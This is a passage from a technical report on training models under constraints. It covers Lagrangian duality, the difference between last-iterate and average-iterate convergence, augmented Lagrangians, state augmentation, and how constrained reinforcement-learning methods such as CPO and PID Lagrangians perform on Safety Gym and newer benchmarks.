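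The failure on the jump is easier to trace. A ReLU network with five nonzero weights can approximate the jump to within a root-mean-square error of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but it needs weights as large as 1/ε, so an error of 0.001 would require a weight of a million. Training started with weights near zero and used a learning rate that shrank over time, and the weights never grew large enough. Ideal solutions under nonconvex constraints can have such jumps. Still, two digits of accuracy may be enough when a limit is loose, and the networks were more versatile than compressed sensing. Adcock and Dexter also caution that they tested only one of many possible setups.

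### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can compute

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, prove a limit that applies to every training algorithm. They consider the recovery of an unknown vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, as in a shortened MRI scan, by solving an optimization problem that favors vectors with few nonzero entries. The algorithm receives training data to any finite precision it asks for. For every whole number K above 2, they construct a class of such problems for which accurate networks exist, but

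- no algorithm, even a randomized one, can produce a network correct to K digits with probability above ½
- some algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but no algorithm can do so with a fixed limit on the amount of training data
- some algorithm can reach K − 2 digits from a limited number of training samples.

They illustrated the first point on a problem with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements, training two kinds of network on 8,000 samples. Both networks missed every target accuracy. Their errors were 0.30 and 0.26 for a target of 0.1, 0.0030 and 0.0026 for a target of 0.001, and 3.0 and 1.5 millionths for a target of one millionth. Raising the precision of the data from about one part in a thousand to one part in a billion made no useful difference.

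However, this theorem does not refute the oracle assumption, because it concerns the distance between the network's output and a true minimizer, while an oracle only has to achieve a nearly minimal value. Colbrook notes in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, slides on the result, that a nearly minimal value does not generally imply closeness to a minimizer. Similarly, *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute perfect loss-minimizing weights for a certain shallow ReLU network, but this does not rule out approximating the function those weights define. The barrier can also be too small to cause harm, since a failure at the sixth digit hardly matters when the harm limit is 0.01. Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions, typical of MRI, under which an algorithm can construct stable networks. The error of these networks shrinks exponentially with depth, down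 to a level that depends on the noise and on how far the image departs from the assumed structure.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a result closer to a safety requirement. For many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks of a fixed architecture produces classifiers that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist. A developer who limits the loss on slightly distorted inputs is looking for such a network, but its existence does not guarantee that training will find it.

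### Policy gradients without an oracle

In reinforcement learning, one can prove convergence without assuming that training solves each weighted problem. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, take one policy step and one multiplier step at a time. They use the natural policy gradient, which rescales the ordinary gradient according to how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. For a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate weight for every action in every state, the step is

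$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}A_t(s,a)\Big).$$

Here $\eta_1$ is a step size, and the advantage $A_t(s,a)$ is the expected gain in the weighted reward from taking action a in state s instead of following the current policy. The update makes better actions more likely in every state at once. The multiplier then rises or falls with the constraint value but cannot exceed $2/((1-\gamma)\xi)$, where ξ is the margin of strict feasibility.

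With one constraint, rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients, they prove that after T steps

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(P^\star-V_0(\pi_t)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},\qquad
\Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(c_1-V_1(\pi_t)\big)\Big]_+\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T},$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The problem is nonconvex in the policy's weights, yet these bounds contain no δ and do not depend on the number of states or actions. For ordinary policy gradients on a table of probabilities, Ding and colleagues could prove only a rate of $1/T^{1/4}$, with a factor that grows with the table and a restrictive condition on the starting policy.

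The constants are large. At γ = 0.99, where the highest possible value is 100, the first bound falls to 1 only after 4.9 billion steps. If the algorithm has to estimate gradients from simulated runs, the number of runs needed for an accuracy of ε grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for the tabular case that needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples and leaves no constraint violation. The method solves for the occupancy measure directly, which makes the problem linear, and tightens the constraints slightly. It requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action.

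A table is too large for most real tasks. Ding and colleagues therefore also study log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features. Each step now fits the action values, the total rewards expected after each action, by least squares. The rate is still $1/\sqrt T$, but two errors remain. The bound on lost reward gains the term

$$\frac{2+4/\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{|A|\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa|A|\,\varepsilon_{\text{est}}}{1-\gamma}}\right),$$

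where |A| is the number of actions. The estimation error $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ comes from solving the least-squares problem imperfectly, and more samples reduce it. The transfer error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the mean squared error of the best fit in the states that the optimal policy visits, although the data come from the current policy. The factor κ is large if the starting distribution explores too little of what the optimal policy needs. The bound on the constraint violation contains the same two square roots, multiplied by (4 + 2ξ)/(1 − γ).

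With γ = 0.99, four actions and a margin of 20, keeping the transfer term in the reward bound below 1 requires a typical error of at most 0.00002 in action values that can reach 100. For the constraint violation, a typical error of 0.0001 is small enough. These requirements are severe, but a fit to measured values is easier to check than closeness to every possible policy. Nobody can directly check the fit in the states the optimal policy visits, because that policy is unknown.

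Ding and colleagues prove a similar result for general smooth policies, which can include neural networks. Instead of an oracle, they assume that at every training step, some weighted sum of the derivatives of the network's log-probabilities comes close to the advantages. The networks that training passes through must meet this condition, so the existence of a good network elsewhere in the class does not guarantee it.

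These bounds all apply to averages over the policies seen during training, so slack at one step can offset a violation at another. Averaging the policies' occupancy measures gives a single policy with the average values, but a restricted class of networks may not contain that policy.

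## Why can the final model break its constraints when the multipliers are right?

Multipliers set the penalty for violating constraints, but even with the right multipliers, a model that satisfies the constraints and one that violates them can do equally well on the penalized objective. Training may then return either model, or switch between them for as long as it runs. Averages over all the models seen in training behave much better, which is why so many convergence theorems are about averages. These theorems guarantee little about the last model, or last iterate, which is the one developers usually deploy.

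### Two wrong policies with the right average

In the earlier example, policy A has reward 1 and cost 1, policy B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost may not exceed 0.5. The best multiplier is 1. If dual ascent starts with a multiplier of 0 and a step size of 0.3, A is the best response until the multiplier passes 1. A exceeds the cost limit by 0.5, so each round of A raises the multiplier by 0.15. After seven rounds the multiplier reaches 1.05, where B is the best response. B is 0.5 below the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.90, and from then on the method alternates between A and B.

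A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1 but doesn't stop the alternation. Adding every mixture of A and B to the class closes the duality gap but doesn't help either, because a mixture is a best response only when the multiplier is exactly 1, and at that value A and B are best responses too.

The average is much better behaved. After 1,000 rounds the method has chosen A 503 times, so the average cost and the average reward are both 0.503. This follows from the update rule. Each multiplier rises by the step size η times the violation, and the rule that it can't go below zero only ever pushes it up. Starting from zero, after T rounds,

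$$\text{average violation}\le\frac{\mu_T}{\eta T}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the bound shrinks as 1/T for any function class. Chamon and colleagues prove a similar result for a model drawn at random from all the rounds, and also bound its main loss.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a central area between them. From the center it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or go back. Choosing between the two moves with equal probability is optimal. But if both multipliers are below 1, the best response returns to the center as often as possible, and if either is above 1, it stays in one region for good. Neither policy meets both requirements. If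 both multipliers equal 1, every policy has the same Lagrangian, so knowing the right multipliers doesn't help find the right policy.

They expect this to be common because constrained problems often have only randomized solutions. With the multipliers fixed, the Lagrangian is a reinforcement-learning problem without constraints, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. When the constrained problem has only randomized solutions, that deterministic policy is a best response at the right multipliers but doesn't solve the constrained problem.

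### Gradient steps that spiral outward

Small gradient steps on the model and the multiplier together can do even worse than alternate. Consider a model with a single weight x, an objective that is always zero, and the constraint x = 0. With a multiplier y, which may be negative because the constraint is an equality, the Lagrangian is xy. Simultaneous steps of size η give

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta x_t,$$

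and therefore

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

The pair moves around the solution (0, 0), and its distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step. With η = 0.1 that is only 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps the pair is 145 times as far away as it started. If the multiplier's step uses the new value of x instead of the old one, the pair stays within a bounded loop (for η below 2) but never converges.

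Averaging also helps here if the step size suits the length of training. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the final pair is 1.65 times as far from the solution as the starting pair, but the average of x differs from zero by at most 2.7% of the starting distance.

### Some best response, but not every one

In their main supervised theorem, Chamon and colleagues prove that "there exists" a best response at the optimal multipliers that nearly satisfies the constraints. With one constraint, this is true because some weighted average of the best responses' constraint values at the optimal multiplier meets the limit, so at least one of the values must meet it.

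With two constraints, even the existence claim can fail. For example, the earlier chatbot might have a harm limit of 0.015 on each of two topics. One network scores 0 on the first topic and 0.02 on the second, another scores the reverse, and both have an unhelpfulness of 0.2. The class now also contains a network for every compromise between them, such as one that scores just under 0.01 on both topics, but each compromise has an unhelpfulness of 0.2001.

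The best multipliers are still zero and the dual value is still 0.2, so the duality gap is at most 0.0001. But only the first two networks are best responses at those multipliers, and each exceeds a limit by 0.005. A finer set of compromises, with unhelpfulness even closer to 0.2, would shrink the duality gap and the parametrization gap ν without reducing this violation. All the theorem's conditions can hold in this example, since the losses can be linear in the network's output. The theorem's bound on the optimal value still holds, but its claim about the constraints needs a further assumption when there is more than one constraint.

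### When every best response nearly complies

Elenter and colleagues make such an assumption and prove a bound for every best response. They require the main loss to be strongly convex in the model's outputs, which means that averaging two models' outputs gives a lower loss than the average of their losses, by an amount that grows with the squared distance between the outputs. In the chatbot example, the compromise would then be clearly more helpful than the two networks at the extremes, so those networks would no longer be best responses.

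The main step of the argument is short. Let φ be the best response in the ideal class at the networks' optimal multipliers μ, and f any best response among the networks. Some network lies within ν of φ, and f does at least as well as that network. If every loss changes by at most M times the change in the outputs, the Lagrangian of f is at most $M\nu(1+\|\mu\|_1)$ above that of φ. If α is the strong convexity constant, it is also at least $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|f-\varphi\|^2$ above. Together these give

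$$\|f-\varphi\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2M\nu(1+\|\mu\|_1)}{\alpha}},$$

where distance is the root-mean-square difference between outputs. The square root of ν appears because a loss is flat near its minimum, so a small error in value allows a much larger error in the model.

Elenter and colleagues then compare φ with $\varphi^\star$, the solution of the ideal constrained problem, whose multipliers may be different. Writing $C_i(f)$ for the average of constraint loss i, and m for the number of constraints, their theorem is

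$$\max_i|C_i(f)-C_i(\varphi^\star)|\le M\Big[1+\frac{M\beta}{\sigma\alpha}(1+\Delta)\Big]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\nu(1+\|\mu\|_1)}{\alpha}}.$$

Here β limits how quickly the slopes of the losses change, and Δ is the larger of two sums of multipliers, one for the networks and one for the ideal class. Since the ideal solution meets every constraint, this also bounds the final model's violation.

The constant σ comes from assuming that the constraints' Jacobian, the list of their derivatives at the ideal solution, has full rank. This means that no constraint's derivative is a combination of the others. Redundant constraints break this condition. So does a constraint that penalizes a model's sensitivity to some attribute if the ideal model ignores that attribute, because the penalty is then at its minimum and its derivative is zero. Elenter and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners can't fully control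 this condition, unlike the others.

With one constraint, M = α = β = σ = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that add up to 5, the factor in brackets is 7 and the square root is 0.346, so the bound is about 2.4. That is too large to guarantee anything about losses between 0 and 1.

A shorter argument gives a tighter bound on the violation alone. Every best response is within the distance above of the same φ, so any two of them are within twice that distance of each other. Some weighted average of their constraint values meets every limit. Therefore, no best response can exceed a limit by more than $2M\sqrt{2M\nu(1+\|\mu\|_1)/\alpha}$, which is 0.69 in the example. The bound holds without the Jacobian condition, but it doesn't imply that the constraint values are close to those of the ideal solution.

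| ν | Bound of Elenter and colleagues | Bound from the shorter argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.069 |
| 0.000001 | 0.024 | 0.007 |

For a chatbot with a harm limit of 0.01, even an excess of 0.01 would mean twice the permitted harm. The shorter argument would guarantee an excess of at most 0.01 only if ν were about 0.000002 or smaller.

Strong convexity is also a restrictive assumption. Squared error satisfies it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in a network's raw scores, but for two classes its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. At p = 0.999 the curvature is about 0.001, and a small α makes the bound looser because α is in the denominator. If the outputs are probabilities instead, the curvature is large enough, but the slope grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so no finite M bounds it.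 The theorem doesn't cover limits on rates, such as the share of applicants rejected, because rates aren't convex.

These results require the optimal multipliers. Elenter and colleagues extend their bound to the best multipliers found in a finite number of rounds by adding the errors from the step size and from imperfect training to ν under the square root. With the same unit constants and ν = 0, multipliers whose dual value is only 0.0001 below the best still allow a violation of 0.1.

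### What happened on COMPAS

Elenter and colleagues trained a two-layer network to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. The constraints limited how much the predictions could change, on average, when only a defendant's recorded gender or race changed.

The oscillation was visible after accuracy had settled, about halfway through training. From then on, the model violated each constraint but one on 30% to 45% of iterations, and it violated at least one constraint on 85% of them. Stopping training at an arbitrary point would therefore probably have produced a model that violated a constraint.

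The violations were small, though. The last model's accuracy and the size of its violations were close to those of a predictor that draws a model at random from the training run for each prediction. An unconstrained network was slightly more accurate than either but more sensitive to gender and race.

The experiment also varied how rich the model was, and the largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as richness increased. This is the most useful evidence for the theorem, because it isn't obvious that a larger class should make constraints easier to satisfy at the end of training. But the experiment controlled richness by projecting the data onto fewer dimensions with a fixed random map, which removes information from the inputs as well as limiting what the network can represent. If the violation follows √ν, a tenfold drop means that ν fell a hundredfold. The experiment didn't measure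 ν, so it supports the theorem's prediction that violations fall as richness increases, but not the predicted rate.

### Drawing a model at random

The oldest remedy is to deploy a random mixture of the classifiers produced during training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) treats training as a game between a player who picks classifiers and a player who sets the multipliers. In each round, the classifier player calls an ordinary learning algorithm once with weighted examples. The multiplier player then raises the multipliers on the constraints that the classifier breaks, keeping their total under a cap. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a chosen tolerance by deviating from their average play. It outputs the mixture, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each prediction. Kearns and colleagues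 extended the approach in 2018 to groups defined by combinations of attributes.

Randomization removes the duality gap, so this method doesn't need a rich function class. It still needs the learning algorithm to find a best response in every round. The guarantee covers only the average over draws, and two identical loan applicants can get different decisions. Elenter and colleagues object that randomization makes decisions harder to explain.

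Storage is another obstacle. *FIFA* (2022) points out that the method must keep every intermediate model, which is less feasible for very large networks. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, consider mixtures of only a few models. A small mixture is enough in principle. Choosing weights for the saved models to minimize the average loss within m limits is a linear program. The weights must also add up to 1. Such a program has a solution with at most m + 1 nonzero weights, so two models are enough when there is one constraint.

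If the losses are convex in the outputs, the developer does not need to draw a model at random, because running all the selected models and averaging their outputs does at least as well. When there are only a few constraints, this gives a deterministic predictor made from a handful of networks. If the losses are nonconvex, averaging may do worse than the random draw.

### Regularized and optimistic updates

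In reinforcement learning, strong convexity is missing altogether, because values are linear in the time a policy spends on each action. Regularization adds some curvature. The usual choice is to reward the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, with a small weight τ. In the two-policy example, the best response then chooses A with probability

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{(\mu-1)/\tau}}.$$

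At μ = 1 this is exactly 0.5, so the right multiplier now determines a single policy, which meets the limit. But the cost is sensitive to small errors in the multiplier. With τ = 0.01, a multiplier of 0.99 gives a cost of 0.73. To keep the cost within 0.01 of the limit, the multiplier has to be accurate to 0.0004.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves the strongest result of this type so far. Its method regularizes both the policy and the multipliers. From a good starting point, each round takes one policy step and one much smaller multiplier step. Because the multipliers change slowly, so does the best response to them, and the policy can keep up with it. After the last multiplier step, a few more policy steps produce the policy to deploy. For policies with a separate weight for each state and action, this final policy comes within order ε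 of the best reward and of satisfying every limit after roughly $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ policy updates. For ε = 0.01, that is 10 million updates, ignoring constant factors.

One test of the new method was a choice between two actions. One action earns the main reward, but the agent must take the other with a probability of at least 0.7. The natural policy gradient method of Ding, Zhang and colleagues oscillated, while the new method settled on the right mixture within 1,000 iterations. The new method also converged faster than five earlier methods on two small grid problems with 21 and 25 states.

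The extension to larger problems covers log-linear policies but not neural networks. The policies' features must fit the regularized action values everywhere with an error of at most order $\varepsilon^4$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\varepsilon^4$ is one part in 100 million. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, whose sixth-root bound came up earlier, allows general policies, but Lu and colleagues note that it assumes Fisher non-degeneracy, which requires every change in the weights to alter the action probabilities noticeably. Log-linear policies violate this assumption. Ordinary ReLU networks do too, because doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's output unchanged.

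Optimistic updates add no regularization. They extrapolate from the last two gradients, replacing $y_t$ in the step for x by $2y_t-y_{t-1}$, and likewise for the other step. For the Lagrangian xy with η below ½, each step then eventually multiplies the distance to the solution by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}},$$

which is less than 1. With η = 0.1, the distance after 1,000 steps is under 1% of what it was, compared with 145 times as much for plain steps. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models.

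The theory is less satisfying for constrained reinforcement learning. According to Lu and colleagues, one optimistic method has a fast rate that depends on constants that may be unbounded, and the guarantee for another, ReLOAD, includes no rate. Neither regularization nor optimism can produce a compromise policy that the class doesn't contain. If A and B are the only policies, the last iterate can converge only to A or B.

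### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared violation, so each additional unit of violation is penalized more than the last. In the two-policy example with mixtures, suppose the penalty weight is 10. At a multiplier of 0, the best response is now the mixture with a cost of 0.6 instead of A. At a multiplier of 1, it is the mixture with a cost of exactly 0.5. With the multiplier update from *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the excess cost halves every round, from 0.1 to 0.05 and so on.

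This method also gives the correct answer if the class contains only A and B, although that answer is B, which is useless. With a penalty weight of 10, the penalty for A's large violation outweighs its reward, so B is the best response from the start. However, a heavy penalty makes training harder because the objective then changes much more steeply in some directions than in others.

Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best reward and of the limits after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The proof assumes that training solves the penalized problem more accurately each round, with an error of order $1/t^2$ in round t. That accuracy is harder to provide than for an ordinary Lagrangian, because the effective reward depends on how far the current policy is from its limits, and standard convergence proofs assume a fixed reward.

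For a table of action probabilities, they prove that a suitable training method exists if the agent has some chance of starting in every state. Training then takes about $1/\varepsilon^6$ policy updates in total. For log-linear policies, the mismatch between each ideal update and the nearest policy in the class must be at most of order $\varepsilon^{16}$, according to the comparison in their later paper. Even for a loose target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{-16}$.

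The experimental results look better than this condition suggests. On the 21-state grid with 60 features, too few to represent every state and action separately, the augmented Lagrangian's final policy reliably became optimal. A standard multiplier method with no guarantee did about as well, while ReLOAD and an earlier regularized method did poorly.

### Letting the multipliers run after deployment

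Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the oscillation and use it. Their method, state augmentation, gives the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. During training, the policy learns a best response to each of many combinations of states and multipliers. After deployment, the multipliers keep changing according to how well the agent is meeting its requirements. Each multiplier tracks the accumulated shortfall, and when it grows large enough, the agent changes its behavior.

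They prove that the agent's long-run averages satisfy every requirement with probability one, and that its expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where B bounds how far each constraint reward can be from its requirement. The policy does not have to converge. In the monitoring problem, the agent switched between always leaving a region and always staying there. It did not spend the required share of time in the region during any single stretch of ten steps, but it averaged one third overall. In a larger test, an agent on a continuous map had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

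State augmentation improves on the earlier lottery between A and B, which leaves half of the systems with twice the permitted cost. With state augmentation, every system's average cost approaches 0.5. With a step size of 0.3 and a starting multiplier of 0, each system runs A for the first seven rounds, and its total cost never exceeds the permitted total by more than 3.5. A larger step size reduces this excess but weakens the guarantee on reward.

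The proof assumes that the policy is a best response at every multiplier that arises, so the network must be able to approximate that policy, and training must find it, over a larger set of inputs. Some imprecision may help, though. If the network changes gradually from A to B as the multiplier passes 1, instead of jumping, the process can settle on the mixture that meets the limit, much as it does with entropy regularization.

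The agent also has to measure its own constraint rewards after deployment. A chatbot, for example, would need a harm score for its replies while it is in use. The guarantee is about long-run averages, so the method suits limits on running totals, such as energy use, where the agent can make up for an excess later. It offers little protection against irreversible harm.

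## How well do trained policies keep their limits in reinforcement-learning tests?

On simulated robots, the better multiplier methods usually finish training with an average cost near or below the limit, though sometimes only because the robot has learned to do very little. Many exceed the limit during training, and one run of a method can finish above it while another finishes below. There is good evidence that imperfect training causes some of these violations, but almost no evidence about the effect of network size, because most studies use one network throughout.

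### A bound for every update

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training, not just the final one, to stay near its limits. Their method, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those close to the current one and with predicted cost within the limit. The agent has no data yet on which states a new policy would visit, so it predicts reward and cost as if the new policy visited the same states as the current one.

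Write $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected discounted cost of a policy, d for its limit and $\pi_k$ for the policy after k updates. "Close" means that the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, averages at most δ over the visited states. The true cost of the new policy then satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

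Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action with the new policy and then going back to the old one.

This bound holds for any class that contains the current policy, even if the class is far from universal. The excesses from successive updates don't add up, because each bound starts from the limit itself. But the excess it allows can be greater than the largest possible cost. If each step costs at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, yet with δ = 0.01 and $\epsilon_C=0.1$ the bound allows an excess of 140. To bring that down to 1, δ would have to be about 0.0000005.

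Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never breaks the limits, but its steps would be very small when the discount factor γ is close to 1, so they settled for the weaker guarantee. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), a later method for limits on individual states, also accepts a weaker guarantee to avoid such small steps.

Even the weaker guarantee assumes that the algorithm solves each update problem exactly. The implementation takes several shortcuts:

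- It replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations in the network's weights, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one.
- It solves the resulting equations approximately, because the matrix involved is too large to invert.
- It uses averages over sampled runs in place of expectations.
- It shrinks the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint.
- If no nearby policy seems to satisfy the constraint, it ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost.

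To allow for these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin in most tasks by giving the agent an extra penalty equal to the predicted probability that it would soon enter an unsafe state.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on a simulated point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the tests used 5 or 10 independent training runs. CPO held the cost close to the limit in every task. An ordinary multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. In one task its cost spiked when the ant learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough to match the new behavior.

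### Safety Gym reversed the ranking

Two years later, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) tested CPO on harder tasks and got the opposite result. Its benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 environments in which a point robot, a car or a four-legged robot (Doggo) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes in every episode. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

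They compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two standard algorithms that keep each policy update small, and with versions of both that add a learned multiplier. All used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each. The table gives averages over the 18 environments and three seeds, as fractions of unconstrained PPO's result.

| Method | Reward | Final excess over the limit | Cost over all of training |
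|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess. The simpler methods removed nearly all of it but gave up most of the reward. On the Doggo tasks, unconstrained PPO learned to walk, but the PPO version of the simpler methods earned a reward of 0.0, so it kept its limit without doing the task. CPO earned some reward on these tasks, but its excess was slightly larger than that of unconstrained PPO.

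Ray and colleagues blame "approximation errors" in CPO. In this report's terms, the shortcuts listed above cause optimization and estimation error and don't affect what the network can represent. They also tested CPO without the extra safety cost. This may have made CPO look worse, although Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO nearly met its limits without that cost on their easier tasks.

### Multipliers as controllers

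The ordinary multiplier update adds up past violations. Engineers call this integral control, and its tendency to overshoot is well known. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added the other two terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. If $\Delta_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ is the current violation, the multiplier becomes

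$$\mu_k=\big[K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D[J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})]_+\big]_+,\qquad I_k=[I_{k-1}+\Delta_k]_+,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ again replaces negative numbers with zero. The proportional term responds to the present violation at once and disappears when the violation does. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is still climbing, even if it is below the limit. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the ordinary method.

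The spiraling example from the previous section, with weight x and multiplier y, shows why this helps. If the penalty coefficient is y + x instead of y, so that it includes the current violation, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 5% per step on average instead of growing by 0.5%.

Stooke and colleagues summed all violations over training in four Safety Gym tasks, with four runs per setting. The proportional term lowered this total in every task for a wide range of integral step sizes. A large integral step also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term removed most of the remaining overshoot.

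*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the idea with a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats both earlier rules as special cases. Its tests are also all in simulation.

### Costs in newer benchmarks

Later comparisons are less favorable to PID updates. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots and tasks. Ji and colleagues report that the PID version of PPO spent less of its training far above the limit than the ordinary multiplier version did. In their table of results, however, the PID version exceeds the limit in 11 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for the ordinary version and 12 for CPO. Tasks with a speed limit were easier. Ji and colleagues state that every constrained algorithm complied on those, but in the same table TRPO with a multiplier is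 at 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied eight of these tasks in OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. They used two cost limits per task, 10 seeds and 35 million steps per run. For each limit they also picked the best fixed multiplier from a sweep of 25 values. Some of the achieved costs, with standard deviations across seeds, were:

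| Task and limit | Best fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, 10 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Point Goal, 25 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| Point Circle, 25 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| Hopper Velocity, 25 | 6.3 ± 6.3 | 24.5 ± 6.2 | 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Ant Velocity, 400 | 506 ± 296 | 323 ± 163 | 377 ± 132 |

With the ordinary update, the average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, and never by more than 11%. It exceeded the limit in 7 combinations with the PID update and in 7 with the fixed multiplier.

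Spoor and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of PID control in general because it used a single setting, with no derivative term and an integral step of 0.0001. At that step, a violation of 17 raises the integral part of the multiplier by only 0.0017 per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates in a run. This slow increase may explain why the cost was 27.5 under a limit of 10.

In *CRAX*, the largest recent comparison, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster simulator and trained each policy for 500 million steps. They tested seven constrained methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 10 seeds and a cost limit of 25. For each method, the table gives the percentage of tasks in which the final policy's average cost was below the limit, and the number of tasks, out of 24 when each difficulty level is counted separately, in which it had the highest reward among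 compliant methods.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best compliant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO with multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, a relative of CPO | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| P3O, a penalty that grows after violations | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |

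The ordinary multiplier again met the limit most reliably but earned little reward. The Level 1 percentages overstate how well the methods keep the limit, since even unconstrained PPO stays within it on two of the eight tasks.

Tomilin and colleagues also tested PPO with a multiplier after changing the limit from 25 to either 15 or 35. Its cost rose and fell with the limit in every task, and tightening the limit reduced reward much more than loosening it increased reward. The duality theory predicts this asymmetry, because the best reward over all policies is a concave function of the limit.

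### Safe on average, safe at the end

A policy that complies at the end of training may have been dangerous earlier in training. On Level 1 of the humanoid speed task, Tomilin and colleagues found that three of the four methods they tracked exceeded the limit during training, though all four complied by the end. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit itself. Exceeding the limit does no damage in a simulator, but it would in the real world, where Ray and colleagues expect more training to take place.

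Results also depend on the measure of safety during training. Ray et al. recommend the total cost divided by the number of steps, since it counts everything unsafe that happened. But they acknowledge that a robot whose average cost alternates between 0 and 50 scores the same as one that stays at 25. Stooke et al. and Tomilin et al. add up only the cost above the limit, so safe periods can't cancel out dangerous ones.

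Final costs are also often averages. Spoor and colleagues average over the last 5% of training, which covers about 88 successive policies. That average is closer to the average iterate in the convergence theorems than to the single policy a developer would deploy. Tomilin and colleagues instead run the final policy for 128 test episodes.

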